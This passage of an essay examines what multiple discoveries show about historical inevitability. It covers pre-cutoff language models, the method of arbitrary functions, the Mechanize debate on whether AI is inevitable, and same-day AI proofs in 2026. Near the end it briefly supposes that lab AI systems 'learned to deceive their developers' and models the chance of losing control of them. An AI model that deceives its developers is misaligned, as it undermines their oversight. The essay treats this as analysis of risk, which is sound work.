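Language models might allow a similar experiment on scientific discovery, which the experiments with bacteria and teenagers did not test. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, and it can sometimes produce new ideas. Its developers could train it only on text written before a certain date and see whether it produces what scientists discovered afterwards. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) credits Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, with asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

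Michael Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on text from before 1900. Hla then gave it the evidence that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity, to see whether it would reach their conclusions. Hla thought some of the answers pointed the right way but doubted how much they proved, because later text might have leaked into the training data and the answers were hard to grade reliably. A judge who already knows that light comes in packets of energy can easily read the idea into a vague sentence.

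The choice of evidence is also a problem. In 1900 nobody had picked out the decisive experiments from among hundreds of others, and much of the discovery lay in seeing which results mattered. A model prompted with only the relevant results is spared some of the work Einstein did. Including experiments from after the cutoff also means assuming that somebody would have carried them out.

*GPT-1905*, which Hla posted under the name mhla, describes a companion model of the same size, trained on about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from books and newspapers published before 1905. The training text includes Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity. Models with different cutoff dates are like the samples Lenski froze at different times. If models with successively later cutoffs began to find relativity only after a certain year,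 that would suggest when its prerequisites were available.

Levine and colleagues released a larger model, Talkie, in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters, and they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including scientific journals and patents. They propose testing such models on later inventions, including Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 photocopying patent.

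So far they have reported simpler tests. In one, they scored nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events for surprise, with a higher score when talkie gave the text a lower probability. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This fits the idea that the record of 1930 is less and less useful for predicting later decades, but new names and words would also raise the score, even for events that were easy to foresee.

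In another test, models with the same cutoff were given example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked to write new ones. The correct answers were all single lines or small edits to the examples, far simpler than the work in Turing's paper. For example, given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

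Leakage affects talkie as well. Levine and colleagues write that models like talkie are free of contamination "by construction", but their filter missed some later text, and the model can supply details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. They also used recent Claude models to train talkie to hold conversations, which they admit shaped its behaviour in anachronistic ways. A few sentences from a later textbook could be enough for a model to recall a discovery instead of making it.

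Failures are even harder to interpret than successes. Scanning software garbles old print so badly that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on its raw output learns only 30% as much as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raises this to about 70%. Talkie did worse on standard tests than a model of the same design trained on modern web pages, though removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap in knowledge. Levine and colleagues planned a larger model for summer 2026 and estimate that enough old text survives to train one that matches the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would still be far weaker than the AI systems that proved famous theorems in 2026. If it failed to find general relativity, the most likely explanation would be that it was too weak, since Einstein did find the theory.

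A success without leakage would show that the discovery followed from the written record and didn't require Einstein's particular mind. Researchers could also run the model thousands of times and count how often it succeeded, which would directly measure something close to redundancy. But these runs would be a clustered sample, because they share the same text and training. They would measure how often this kind of model makes the discovery, and human physicists might be better or worse at it.

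The record is also incomplete. Planck and Einstein published mainly in German, while talkie's training text is mostly English. Without the German papers, such a model may lack a prerequisite, as the American biochemists did after 1914.

No cutoff date can show whether the record might have been different. In the model of prerequisites, these tests estimate the chance of a discovery once the prerequisites exist, but not q. To try to estimate q, researchers might train a model on everything printed before 1858 except Malthus's essay and see whether it proposed natural selection. But many authors had quoted, adopted or attacked Malthus by then, so their books would still carry his ideas. Researchers could remove those books too, but without Malthus the same authors would have written other books, which don't exist to train on. Blount, Borland and Lenski could thaw the ancestor of their bacteria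 and let it live through thousands of new generations, but nobody can do the same with the readers and writers of the 1790s.

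## When a historical outcome has an objective probability

The formula for discoveries with shared prerequisites includes q, the share of histories in which those prerequisites exist. Nobody can rerun human history to measure q, and the share means little until each history is given a weight. If historians can choose the weights freely, q only reflects what they already believed. An *objective probability* depends on how the world works, not on anyone's degree of belief. The question is which historical outcomes have one.

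A frequency alone is not enough to give a historical outcome an objective probability. Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, imagines a nation that has 200 presidents in 800 years, 20 of them called James. The frequency is 10%, but nobody would expect further elections to produce Jameses at that rate. By contrast, if half the balls in an urn are red, and people have drawn red about half the time in 10,000 draws, another 500 draws would very probably give about half red again, because the contents of the urn explain the frequency. The best-developed account of how deterministic processes could produce such frequencies begins with a gambling wheel.

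### The wheel

Gallow, in *A Subjectivist’s Guide to Deterministic Chance*, works through a wheel with 36 equal pockets, alternately black and red, each taking up 10 degrees. A fixed pointer starts at the edge of a black pocket. Friction slows the wheel at a constant rate δ, so a wheel that starts at speed V turns through

V² / 2δ

degrees before it stops. Black wins if dividing this number by 20 leaves a remainder below 10, and otherwise red wins.

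Suppose the wheel slows by 20 degrees per second every second. A spin that starts at 360 degrees per second makes exactly nine turns. Black wins at every starting speed from 360 to about 360.56, red wins from there to about 361.11, and then black wins again. Changing the starting speed by one part in 650 is enough to change the colour, so no croupier can aim for one. If a croupier's spins start at between 300 and 420 degrees per second, they cover 216 of these bands, half of them black and half red.

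The croupier may prefer gentle or vigorous spins, but spins at 360.3 degrees per second will be about as common as spins at 360.8. Black and red therefore win about equally often within each pair of neighbouring bands, and so across all 108 pairs. Almost any smooth spread of speeds gives red about half the time, even though the speed of each spin completely determines its colour. If a third of the wheel were red, in equally narrow sections, red would win about a third of the time.

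This is the *method of arbitrary functions*, which derives a stable probability from a process whose outcome frequencies hardly depend on how its starting conditions are distributed. The German philosopher Johannes von Kries had the idea in 1886, and the mathematician Henri Poincaré worked out the case of the wheel in 1896. Strevens calls a process *microconstant* if the same proportion of starting conditions leads to the outcome in every small range of them, down to a certain size. He calls that proportion the *strike ratio*.

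The functions cannot be completely arbitrary, because a machine that always spun the wheel at 360.3 would produce black every time. Gallow describes a real device of this kind, built by the mathematician Persi Diaconis and colleagues, which tosses a coin so precisely that it lands with the same side up as when it went in. Poincaré pointed out that such exceptions disappear as the number of pockets grows without limit, and others have made the same point about ever faster spins. But real wheels have a fixed number of pockets, and croupiers spin them at limited speeds. Gallow adds that air would destroy a wheel spinning at close to the speed of light before it could land on a colour.

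### Three toy histories

The same reasoning applies to a very simple model of history. The starting state is a number x between 0 and 1, and the laws are deterministic, so each state either leads to some outcome X or does not. Nobody knows how likely the starting states are. One guess is that the probability is spread evenly, so the states between a and b have a probability of b − a. Another is a density of 2x, which favours the higher states and gives the same range a probability of b² − a².

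In the *bowl history*, every starting state leads to X, as with Ben-Menahem's marble. In the *wheel history*, the starting states from 0 to 1 are divided into a hundred equal bands, and X happens if the state falls in the first 30% of its band. In the *threshold history*, X happens only if the starting state is below 0.3.

| History | States that lead to X | Probability of X, even spread | Probability of X, density 2x |
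|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | All of them | 1 | 1 |
| Wheel | The first 30% of every band | 0.30 | 0.298 |
| Threshold | Those below 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The figure of 0.298 is the sum of the contributions from the hundred bands. A band starting at a contributes (a + 0.003)² − a², or 0.006a + 0.000009. The hundred values of a add up to 49.5, so the total is 0.297 + 0.0009, or about 0.298.

In the bowl history, X is insensitive to the starting state, and its probability is 1 even if a machine picks the state. In the wheel history, X has a stable chance of about 0.30. A shift of 0.003 in the starting state is always enough to prevent X, so X is highly contingent in any particular run, but the same sensitivity means that its probability hardly depends on the distribution of starting states. In the threshold history, small shifts rarely matter, but the probability depends almost entirely on the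 distribution. A density of 2(1 − x), which gives more weight to the lower states, would raise it to 0.51. The laws of the threshold history don't determine which of the three figures is correct.

Rosenthal (2012), in *Probabilities as Ratios of Ranges in Initial-State Spaces*, turns this difference into a definition. An outcome has probability p if

(length of the part of I that leads to X) / (length of I) ≈ p

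for every interval I of starting states that is not too small. In the wheel history, every interval of length 0.1 gives 0.30. In the threshold history, the interval from 0.1 to 0.2 gives 1 and the interval from 0.6 to 0.7 gives 0, so X has no probability in Rosenthal's sense. Anyone who could influence the starting states there could make X more or less frequent at will.

The wheel and threshold histories are extremes of one family. If the bands have width w and X takes up the first 30% of each, the density 2x gives X a probability of 0.30 − 0.21w. This is 0.279 with ten bands, 0.195 with two, and 0.09 with a single band, which is the threshold history. The narrower the bands are compared with the spread of starting states, the less the probability depends on how those states are distributed.

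A threshold outcome can still have a stable probability if something explains the distribution. Werndl, in *Determinism and Indeterminism*, gives the example of balls that fall from a funnel onto a single nail directly below. There is only one boundary, and balls go left or right depending on which side of it they fall. Half go each way because every normal method of pouring spreads the balls symmetrically around the nail. A historian would need a similar explanation to put a number on a threshold outcome.

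### What multiples sample

Suppose that our history started at 0.15 and that X is the invention of the telephone. If Bell had died early, the state would have moved slightly, perhaps to 0.153, and Gray's work suggests that the telephone would still have been invented from there. The work of other co-discoverers suggests the same for other nearby states.

In the wheel history, evidence like this would be very surprising. If ten nearby states fell independently across several bands, the chance that all ten led to X would be 0.3^10, about six in a million. Multiples are therefore good evidence that a discovery did not depend on accidents as small as who lived and who died. In *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré noted that people who have confirmed a simple law many times refuse to attribute the repeated coincidence to chance, and the same refusal is justified here.

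All the states near 0.15 lead to X in both the bowl history and the threshold history, so ten co-discoverers, or a hundred, are equally likely in either. The agreement of nearby states fits a threshold as well as a bowl, though believers in inevitability take it as a sign of the bowl.

Co-discoverers with different backgrounds sample a wider range. Wallace seems to have reached natural selection without Darwin's analogy to animal breeding, so they might stand at 0.10 and 0.20. That would make a threshold at 0.15 unlikely, but a threshold at 0.21 would fit the two discoveries as well as one at 0.9.

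So an outcome for which we find many multiples may have a less definite probability than a coin toss does. Once the multiples have ruled out narrow bands, three possibilities remain. X may be certain. It may depend on bands that are too wide to show up among the co-discoverers but still narrow compared with the full range of histories in question, which would give it a stable chance. Or its probability may depend on a distribution that nobody has explained.

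In the formula for prerequisites, the chance of a discovery was q(1 − e^(−μ)), where μ is the average number of discoverers when the prerequisites are in place. The factor in brackets looks more like the wheel, because there are many researchers, and whether any one of them finds something depends on what they happen to read, whom they meet and when they fall ill. The factor q looks more like the threshold, because it depends on whether there was a Malthus, a postal service or a paying public. In the toy model, q could be 0.09, 0.30 or 0.51 with the same co-discoverers.

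### Where the smooth spread comes from

Even the wheel history depends on the assumption that the starting states are smoothly spread. The worry, which Rosenthal calls "probabilities in—probabilities out", is that the method would show how one probability leads to another without explaining where either came from.

de Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, argues that this worry is fatal to the idea that the wheel's mechanics make its probabilities objective. The method is a mathematical theorem. If the distribution of speeds describes frequencies, the theorem gives a result about frequencies, and if it describes someone's beliefs, it gives a result about beliefs. The mechanics cannot turn beliefs into facts about the world.

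De Canson illustrates this with an urn that holds six numbered balls, where 1, 3 and 5 are white. Someone who gives each of those three a 10% chance of being drawn should give white a 30% chance. The 30% follows from grouping the balls by colour and doesn't depend on motion, since nothing in the urn moves. The roulette wheel's mechanics likewise group speeds by colour. De Canson accepts that the chance of red is robust, meaning that it hardly changes with the distribution of speeds, but she denies that robustness is a kind of objectivity. The properties of a chaotic system are less stable than those of a roulette wheel, but they are just as objective.

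This is a good argument against deriving probabilities from mechanics alone, but it does not remove the difference between the toy histories. If one historian assumes the starting states are evenly spread and another assumes a density of 2x, their probabilities will differ by 0.002 for the wheel history and by 0.21 for the threshold history. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a probability needs to know which kind of case it comes from, whatever they call the difference.

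Strevens fills the gap with frequencies. On his account, red has a probability of one half if the wheel is microconstant with that strike ratio, the actual speeds in nearly all long series of spins are smoothly spread, and that smoothness is robust. Robustness means that if someone had made another 500 spins, their speeds would very likely have been smoothly spread too. He attributes this robustness to the physiology of human hands, which vary too much to favour one narrow band of speeds over the next. The frequencies are facts about what happened, so the account does not define probability in terms of another probability.

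"Very likely" still needs an interpretation. Strevens takes it to mean that the speeds are smooth in nearly all of the possible worlds closest to ours, and suggests 95% as a reasonable threshold. Rosenthal objects that this requires a way of measuring sets of possible worlds, and that someone could make any frequency look robust or fragile by choosing the measure. The objection is mostly theoretical for a wheel, since nobody seriously doubts what another 500 spins would look like, but it is a practical problem for history, because people who disagree about whether the telephone was inevitable are disagreeing about what happens in nearby worlds.

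Gallow instead takes the chance of red to be how confident a reasonable person would be if they knew how the wheel works but had no evidence about the speed of the spin. Such a person could prefer fast spins to slow ones, but it would be unreasonable to think 360.3 far more likely than 360.8. Gallow requires that the person have no evidence because someone with a tip-off about the next spin could reasonably hold an uneven distribution, even though the tip-off does not change the chance.

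Barry Loewer, a philosopher of physics, objected to accounts like this by asking what a person's ignorance could have to do with how a gas behaves. Gallow answers that the mechanics alone explain the behavior, and that the claim about reasonable belief only specifies which frequencies we should expect given the mechanics. That seems enough for a wheel or a gas. In the threshold history, though, a reasonable person without evidence has little basis for judging the outcome. Gallow suggests that without microconstancy, perhaps we can say only that the chance lies in some wide interval.

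The probability also depends on the starting point. Gallow imagines a slot machine that calculates each number from the one before and pays out when the result falls between 0.222 and 0.223. Its owners rolled a die to choose the first number, called the seed, from six candidates. Only the third candidate leads to a payout on the 300th pull. If we start from the seed, the chance of that payout is about 1 in 1,000, because that is the share of possible seeds that lead to it. If we start from the roll of the die, the chance is 1 in 6. If we start from both the roll and the choice of the six candidates, the chance is again about 1 in 1,000.

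Gallow accepts all of these as genuine chances, and argues that someone who knows the whole story should bet using the 1 in 6 chance. Historians face the same choice when they pick the date of a perturbation, so they have to state that date when they argue about the probability of a discovery.

### What counts as an even spread

Rosenthal raises a further problem, which is that the probability can depend on how we measure the starting state. Suppose one historian describes the threshold history by x and another by y = x². If each assumes that all values of their own variable are equally likely, the first gets 0.30 and the second gets 0.09, because an even spread over y is a density of 2x over x.

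This change of scale makes little difference to the wheel history, because squaring hardly alters the proportions within a narrow band. A stranger scale that stretched the winning part of every band would still be a problem. Gallow replies that the true laws of a system use only reasonably natural quantities, such as speed, and that deciding which quantities are natural is a task for the theory of laws in general. Rosenthal is less confident and leaves the problem open.

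Physics at least has standard quantities, whereas there is no agreed scale for the state of Europe in 1780. One historian might measure the reading public by its size, and another by how many times it had doubled. Probability spread evenly over the first scale is spread very unevenly over the second. The choice of scale would rarely matter where narrow bands of starting conditions lead to different outcomes, but it could determine the answer where the outcome depends on a threshold.

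### Repeated lives and a single history

Some human affairs look like the wheel. Abrams (2012), in *Mechanistic Social Probability*, considers the claim that 25% of a group of ten- to twelve-year-olds from single-parent households in Seattle will have joined a gang by age 18. No child's circumstances guarantee either result, and small accidents can change a life. A relative of Abrams was putting on his coat after a day of interviews at a conference when a passing stranger read his name badge and invited him to an interview on the spot. He got the job and stayed at that university for more than fifty years. Abrams thinks lives are usually this sensitive to small accidents, and that this helps explain why the frequencies in large groups stay steady.

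The method would then apply to populations, where thousands of people go through roughly the same process. The rate of duplication that Hill and Stein found among protein structures could be a stable chance of this kind, since it comes from many separate projects. But even this is a conjecture since, as Werndl notes, nobody has shown that the method's conditions hold for realistic social systems, because the mathematics is extremely difficult.

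The rise of modern science was a single event, and so was the rise of an industry with a use for telephones. Rosenthal says that his probabilities belong to a type of process and not to a single run of it, since a single run has only one starting state. De Canson shows that if we treat one spin of the wheel as a class by itself, all the probability falls on the speed that actually occurred, so the distribution of speeds is no longer smooth and the probability of red is 0 or 1. To get any other number for a unique event, we have to say what it is an instance of, and historians can choose between "Europe after printing", "literate societies" and "human populations".

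People also try to bring about the results they want, whereas croupiers normally can't control theirs. Strevens mentions a trickster who controls a wheel finely enough to get red 75% of the time. Red then has no microconstant probability on that wheel, though it may have a probability that comes from the trickster's habits. In the wheel history, someone who wanted X and could shift the starting state by 0.0035 in either direction could bring it about almost every time. An equally skilful opponent could prevent it almost every time with a shift of only 0.0015, so the 30% probability would not apply in either case.

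People pursuing a goal can make an outcome more like the bowl, and this is the best argument for inevitability on these terms. If many inventors want to send speech down a wire, and each can change course after a failure, they may find a way from very different starting points. But this depends on the inventors existing and wanting to do it, so it supports a high μ more than a high q. When people want opposite things, as in a war, the result may depend on which side can see further ahead and act sooner.

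Unlike a wheel, which gets its starting speed from outside, a society inherits its starting state from its own past. Strevens notes that ecosystems do this too, since each month begins where the last one ended, and he thinks his account can handle them. But the account still requires the process to keep producing smoothly spread states. Where early success makes later success more likely, the process may instead crowd those states together. In Arthur's model of increasing returns, once a technology has captured its market, every later period begins with nearly all the customers using it.

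Arthur's model also illustrates where an objective probability in history is most plausible. If small accidents decide the order in which real customers arrive, each of two equally good technologies could have a stable chance of winning, given that a market for them exists. Whether that market would exist depends on much earlier and larger conditions, which the model does not cover.

The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer have proposed a probability distribution over the starting states of the whole universe. If such a distribution were a law of nature, every later event would have a probability, including the invention of the telephone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance and Initial Conditions* says that such chances, which do not belong to any process, seem like "very strange creatures indeed". Even if they exist, nobody could use them to work out what share of possible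 universes contain someone like Malthus.

So for many large historical outcomes, as for an unprecedented event such as an AI catastrophe, there may be no single probability for experts to discover. But we can sometimes tell that a change made an outcome more likely without knowing its probability. Suppose some change, such as a second patron for research, moves the threshold in the toy history from 0.3 to 0.5 without changing the distribution. The probability of X rises from 0.09 to 0.25 under the density 2x, from 0.30 to 0.50 under an even spread, and from 0.51 to 0.75 under the density 2(1 − x). No distribution makes it fall. A historian with good evidence about what the patron changed can therefore say that the discovery became more likely, without knowing how likely it was.

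## What multiple discoveries imply about AI outcomes

People who use multiple discoveries to argue about artificial intelligence often claim far more than a historian who shows that a second patron made a discovery more likely. The most explicit example comes from Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In October 2025 they argued that physical limits and economic incentives have already fixed the future of civilisation "to a first approximation", so humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone now chooses. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

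They argue that inventors often reach a technology independently soon after it becomes possible, that civilisations without contact developed the same basic technologies, and that attempts to hold back technologies with large advantages have failed. They conclude that, because AI that can do every job would offer an enormous advantage, somebody will build it, and the only real choice is whether to speed it up or wait for others to do so.

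### From aluminium to full automation

For the first step, Barnett and colleagues cite other cases besides the telephone. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found how to extract aluminium by running an electric current through its oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. In the spring of 1937 Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran jet engines within about a month of each other. These pairs are good evidence of redundancy. But Hall and Héroult both needed dynamos to make electricity cheap, and Whittle and von Ohain both lived in countries that wanted faster aircraft. The pairs don't show how likely those conditions were.

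Their example from AI is GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. From Nvidia's revenue they infer that the computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. A gap of two years suggests that many people were ready to use the new chips. It is only one gap, though, and Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies with much longer ones. Greek craftsmen built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and historians know of nothing as complex until the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Both sides chose their examples after the fact, so neither list shows how long the typical gap is. (Both sides also have something to sell. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which develops AI meant to assist individual people.)

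The second step's comparison of civilisations is better evidence, because the Aztecs and the Spaniards had developed separately. It supports the claim that people in suitable climates tend to build farms, cities and states. But Barnett and colleagues need a much more specific claim, about the order in which technologies appear and how people develop them, and the comparison ended before either side had modern science. Drago also doubts that a lack of draught animals explains why Mesoamericans never put wheels to practical use, since people could have pushed barrows. If he is right, people can neglect an invention even when they have everything they need to use it.

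The same invention can also have different effects. Chinese printers used movable type about four centuries before Gutenberg, but their script needed thousands of characters, and most printers kept using carved wooden blocks. In Europe, movable type transformed the book trade within decades. Someone who predicted only that both societies would invent movable type would have been right, but would have missed the difference in its effects, which mattered more.

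The third step concerns bans. Barnett and colleagues accept that regulation nearly ended nuclear power in the United States, but they attribute this to the availability of coal, gas and other substitutes. They think the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries developed despite efforts to stop them. They also cite Catholic monarchies' attempts to control the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and the American government's attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s.

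This list includes only failures, so it can't show how often restrictions succeed, just as a list of multiples can't show how often discoveries are made only once. Several of the restrictions also partly worked. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could have built them. Censorship didn't stop Protestantism in northern Europe, but Protestants made little headway in Spain and Italy, where the authorities policed books and beliefs most strictly. A restriction can fail to abolish a technology and still affect who has it, when they get it and what they do with it.

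Drago also objects that the rule about bans can never be proved wrong. If a technology is possible but nobody develops it, the rule's defenders can say that the technology's advantage was too small or too slow to matter. Barnett and colleagues make roughly this argument about human cloning, saying it would take many decades to give anyone a competitive edge. They may well be right about cloning. But to test the rule, someone would have to list in advance which technologies offer a decisive advantage, then see which of them people develop.

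Drago's main example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised it for years while it could not compete with fossil fuels, and it became cheap as manufacturers gained experience. This is good evidence that deliberate effort can change the order in which technologies mature. It is weaker evidence against Barnett and colleagues' view, because solar panels might have become cheap a few decades later without subsidies. Their claim is about where technology eventually ends up, so an example of a delay cannot refute it.

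The last step of the argument hardly depends on multiple discoveries. Barnett and colleagues compare a person cleaning a room with better tools to a robot that cleans it alone. The person still has to be there, but a company can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Barnett and colleagues think the same is true of nearly every job, so firms and countries that automate fully will outcompete the others. This is the strongest part of the argument, because rivals who all want the same thing can push history toward the same outcome from different starting points.

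But competition only has this effect while there are competitors. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in flight, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have retaliated. After a nuclear war in 1983, people would be very unlikely to have automated the economy by now. Barnett and colleagues leave out this condition, and they don't consider how likely an industrial civilisation is to survive long enough to automate its economy.

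Even if all four steps were sound, people could still affect when automation comes, who owns the machines and how much control people keep over them, so hastening it and waiting would not be the only options. Drago asks why Mechanize needs to recruit engineers if the outcome is certain. Someone can consistently think an outcome certain and still want it sooner. But anyone who thinks it worth working to hasten automation has to accept that others may reasonably think it worth working to delay it.

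### The multiples of 2026

AI has since produced multiples of its own. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s. OpenAI released another proof later the same day. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from an n × n table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows only as a power of n. Valiant conjectured that no calculation that short exists for the permanent.

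The two proofs establish different minimum lengths. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarises them in a blog post, Aaronson (2026), *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's result is that the calculation needs at least about

exp(c (log n)^(4/3))

steps, where c is a positive constant, while OpenAI's has the exponent 5/4 in place of 4/3. Any fixed power of n can be written as exp(k log n), so both bounds eventually exceed every power of n, and Anthropic's is the stronger. At a coarse grain the companies proved the same conjecture, and at a fine grain they proved different theorems.

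Aaronson thinks the techniques in the two proofs look similar. Both proofs seem to compress a calculation and then apply diagonalisation, an old method of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (in Chinese) that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points, and appeared about four hours apart.

The four hours are the time between the companies' publications, so they are weak evidence of how close together the discoveries were. A company with a finished proof has a strong incentive to release it within hours of a rival's, whether its model found the proof that morning or several weeks earlier.

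A month earlier, the two companies' models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logical puzzles take exponentially long to solve in the worst case. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026, in Russian) describes the results as simultaneous and independent.

The third case is harder to assess. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had "separately found" weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't say that the weaknesses were the same. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, for good reasons, so outsiders can't check whether both found the same weaknesses, who was first, or whether either knew that the other had succeeded.

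Still, the companies draw a sensible conclusion from it. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they are moving their own systems to newer standards by mid-2027. If two laboratories could find such weaknesses in 2026, a third with similar models may soon do the same, so defenders should hurry. This reasoning doesn't depend on what would have happened if history had gone differently in 1950.

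Independence would also be hard to judge if one of the discoverers were human. Suppose some biologists discuss unpublished results with an AI model, and the company that built the model later announces the same finding. If the biologists' work never reached the company's research, the finding is a true multiple and good evidence that it would have been made without either group. If it did, there was only one discovery. Outsiders might be unable to tell which had happened.

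Some of the year's largest results each came from one company. Aaronson (2026), *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, credits the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic with proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. It credits OpenAI with showing that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast computers can multiply large tables of numbers, is exactly 9/4.

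With the two shared results in computer science, that makes four, and it is tempting to use them to estimate how much remains undiscovered. Biologists do something similar to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many fish in a second catch have marks. Here each company's results are one catch. Each has three results and they have two in common, so the estimated total is

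3 × 3 / 2 = 4.5

which leaves only half a result that neither company has found.

This estimate is plainly wrong, since neither company has settled whether P equals NP, the most famous problem in the same subject, and countless other problems remain unsolved. The method also fails for fish if some are easy to catch and others never leave the bottom. The two companies found the same results partly because their models are good at the same kinds of problem, so the overlap makes the number of findable results look much too small.

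### What the laboratories share

Anthropic and OpenAI have more in common than Darwin and Wallace did. Both build their models on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Both depend on advanced chips, most of which come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. Their models learn from much the same public text, including the mathematical literature. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and researchers still move between the leading labs. Each company knows roughly what the other is attempting. Every complexity theorist also knew that VP ≠ VNP was a natural warm-up for P ≠ NP.

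So the same-day proofs are strong evidence that losing either company in early November would not have prevented a proof. They are very weak evidence about what would have happened if Google had kept the transformer secret or a war had closed the factories in Taiwan, because either change would have affected both companies. A proof from a laboratory with different chips, model design and training text would be more informative than a third or fourth proof from laboratories like these.

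In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the name "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard method for training networks with many layers, several times between the 1960s and the 1980s, so its invention did not depend on any one person. Yet for decades most researchers did not consider deep networks promising.

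A neural network needs vast numbers of simple multiplications at once, but ordinary processors of the time did calculations mostly one after another. Graphics chips could do many at once because Nvidia and its competitors had designed them to draw images for video games. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on two gaming cards and won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Money and researchers then moved quickly into the field.

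Without video games, someone would probably still have made chips suitable for AI, since film studios, weather forecasters and physicists also want to do many calculations at once. It might have happened more slowly and at a higher price. The games market affected when AI arrived more than the eventual result. It probably also affected the form AI took, since an approach that needed a different sort of chip had little chance of being properly tested. Barnett and colleagues use Nvidia's revenue to date when GPT-4 became possible, but that revenue grew out of the games market.

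Drago thinks three other decisions brought AI forward. Google published the transformer although secrecy might have been more profitable, wealthy donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there didn't expect it to succeed. He concludes that general intelligence is decades closer as a result, and was not predestined to be. The decisions very likely affected the date. But Drago can't observe what would have happened without them any more than Barnett and colleagues can, and rivals matched ChatGPT quickly, which suggests that releasing it saved years at most.

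### Arrival, date, form and catastrophe

"AI is inevitable" can mean at least four things, and multiples bear on each of them differently.

| Claim | What AI's multiples support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Capable AI arrives eventually | No single laboratory was essential once chips and methods existed | How likely the chips and methods were |
| It arrives by a given date | If one leading laboratory stops, others will probably follow soon | How long a change that slowed all of them would last |
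| It arrives in a given form | Laboratories with similar tools build similar systems | Whether other designs would have worked as well |
| It ends in catastrophe | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |

The first claim is already partly confirmed, since AI systems are proving theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. Systems that surpass the best people at everything are still to come. Multiple discoveries make it very likely that the development of such systems will not depend on any one company, as long as the industry continues much as it is.

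The belief that transformative AI must come is older than the evidence for it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society are mostly about history and technological change, so technical expertise can't settle them. They distinguish a strong view, that the transformation is inevitable, from a weak one, that it is likely if progress continues and superhuman AI is feasible. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He was roughly right about when people would start to feel that way, though not because of coal.

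Events since Fisher and Severini wrote have greatly strengthened the weak view. They support the strong view less, because a prediction can come true without having been certain. The strong view would need evidence about histories in which no one developed electronics, and multiple discoveries don't provide it.

The fourth claim depends on the first through a simple product:

P(catastrophe) = P(arrival) × P(catastrophe, given arrival)

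The chance of a catastrophe caused by AI is the chance that AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. Multiple discoveries might persuade someone to raise the first number from 60% to 95%. If the second stayed at 10%, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 6% to 9.5%. If the second were 0.1%, the chance of catastrophe would stay below 0.1%. A high chance of arrival therefore only sets an upper limit on the chance of catastrophe, and a limit of 95% is hardly informative.

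Redundancy affects the second factor in one way. Suppose five companies each develop a dangerous system, each has a 2% chance of losing control of it, and a single loss of control would cause a catastrophe. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. If the companies are so alike that all would fail in the same circumstances, it is only 2%. Having several developers makes arrival more certain, but it also creates more chances for something to go wrong. But developers who are alike in every way would get no warning from one another.

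Repeated failures are a kind of multiple that would bear directly on catastrophe. If ten laboratories trained powerful systems with different methods, and all ten systems learned to deceive their developers, we would have good reason to think that such systems tend to deceive. If all ten laboratories used the same method, the result would mostly be evidence about that method. Independent discoveries of the same theorem, however many, provide no comparable evidence.

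### Two kinds of 10% risk

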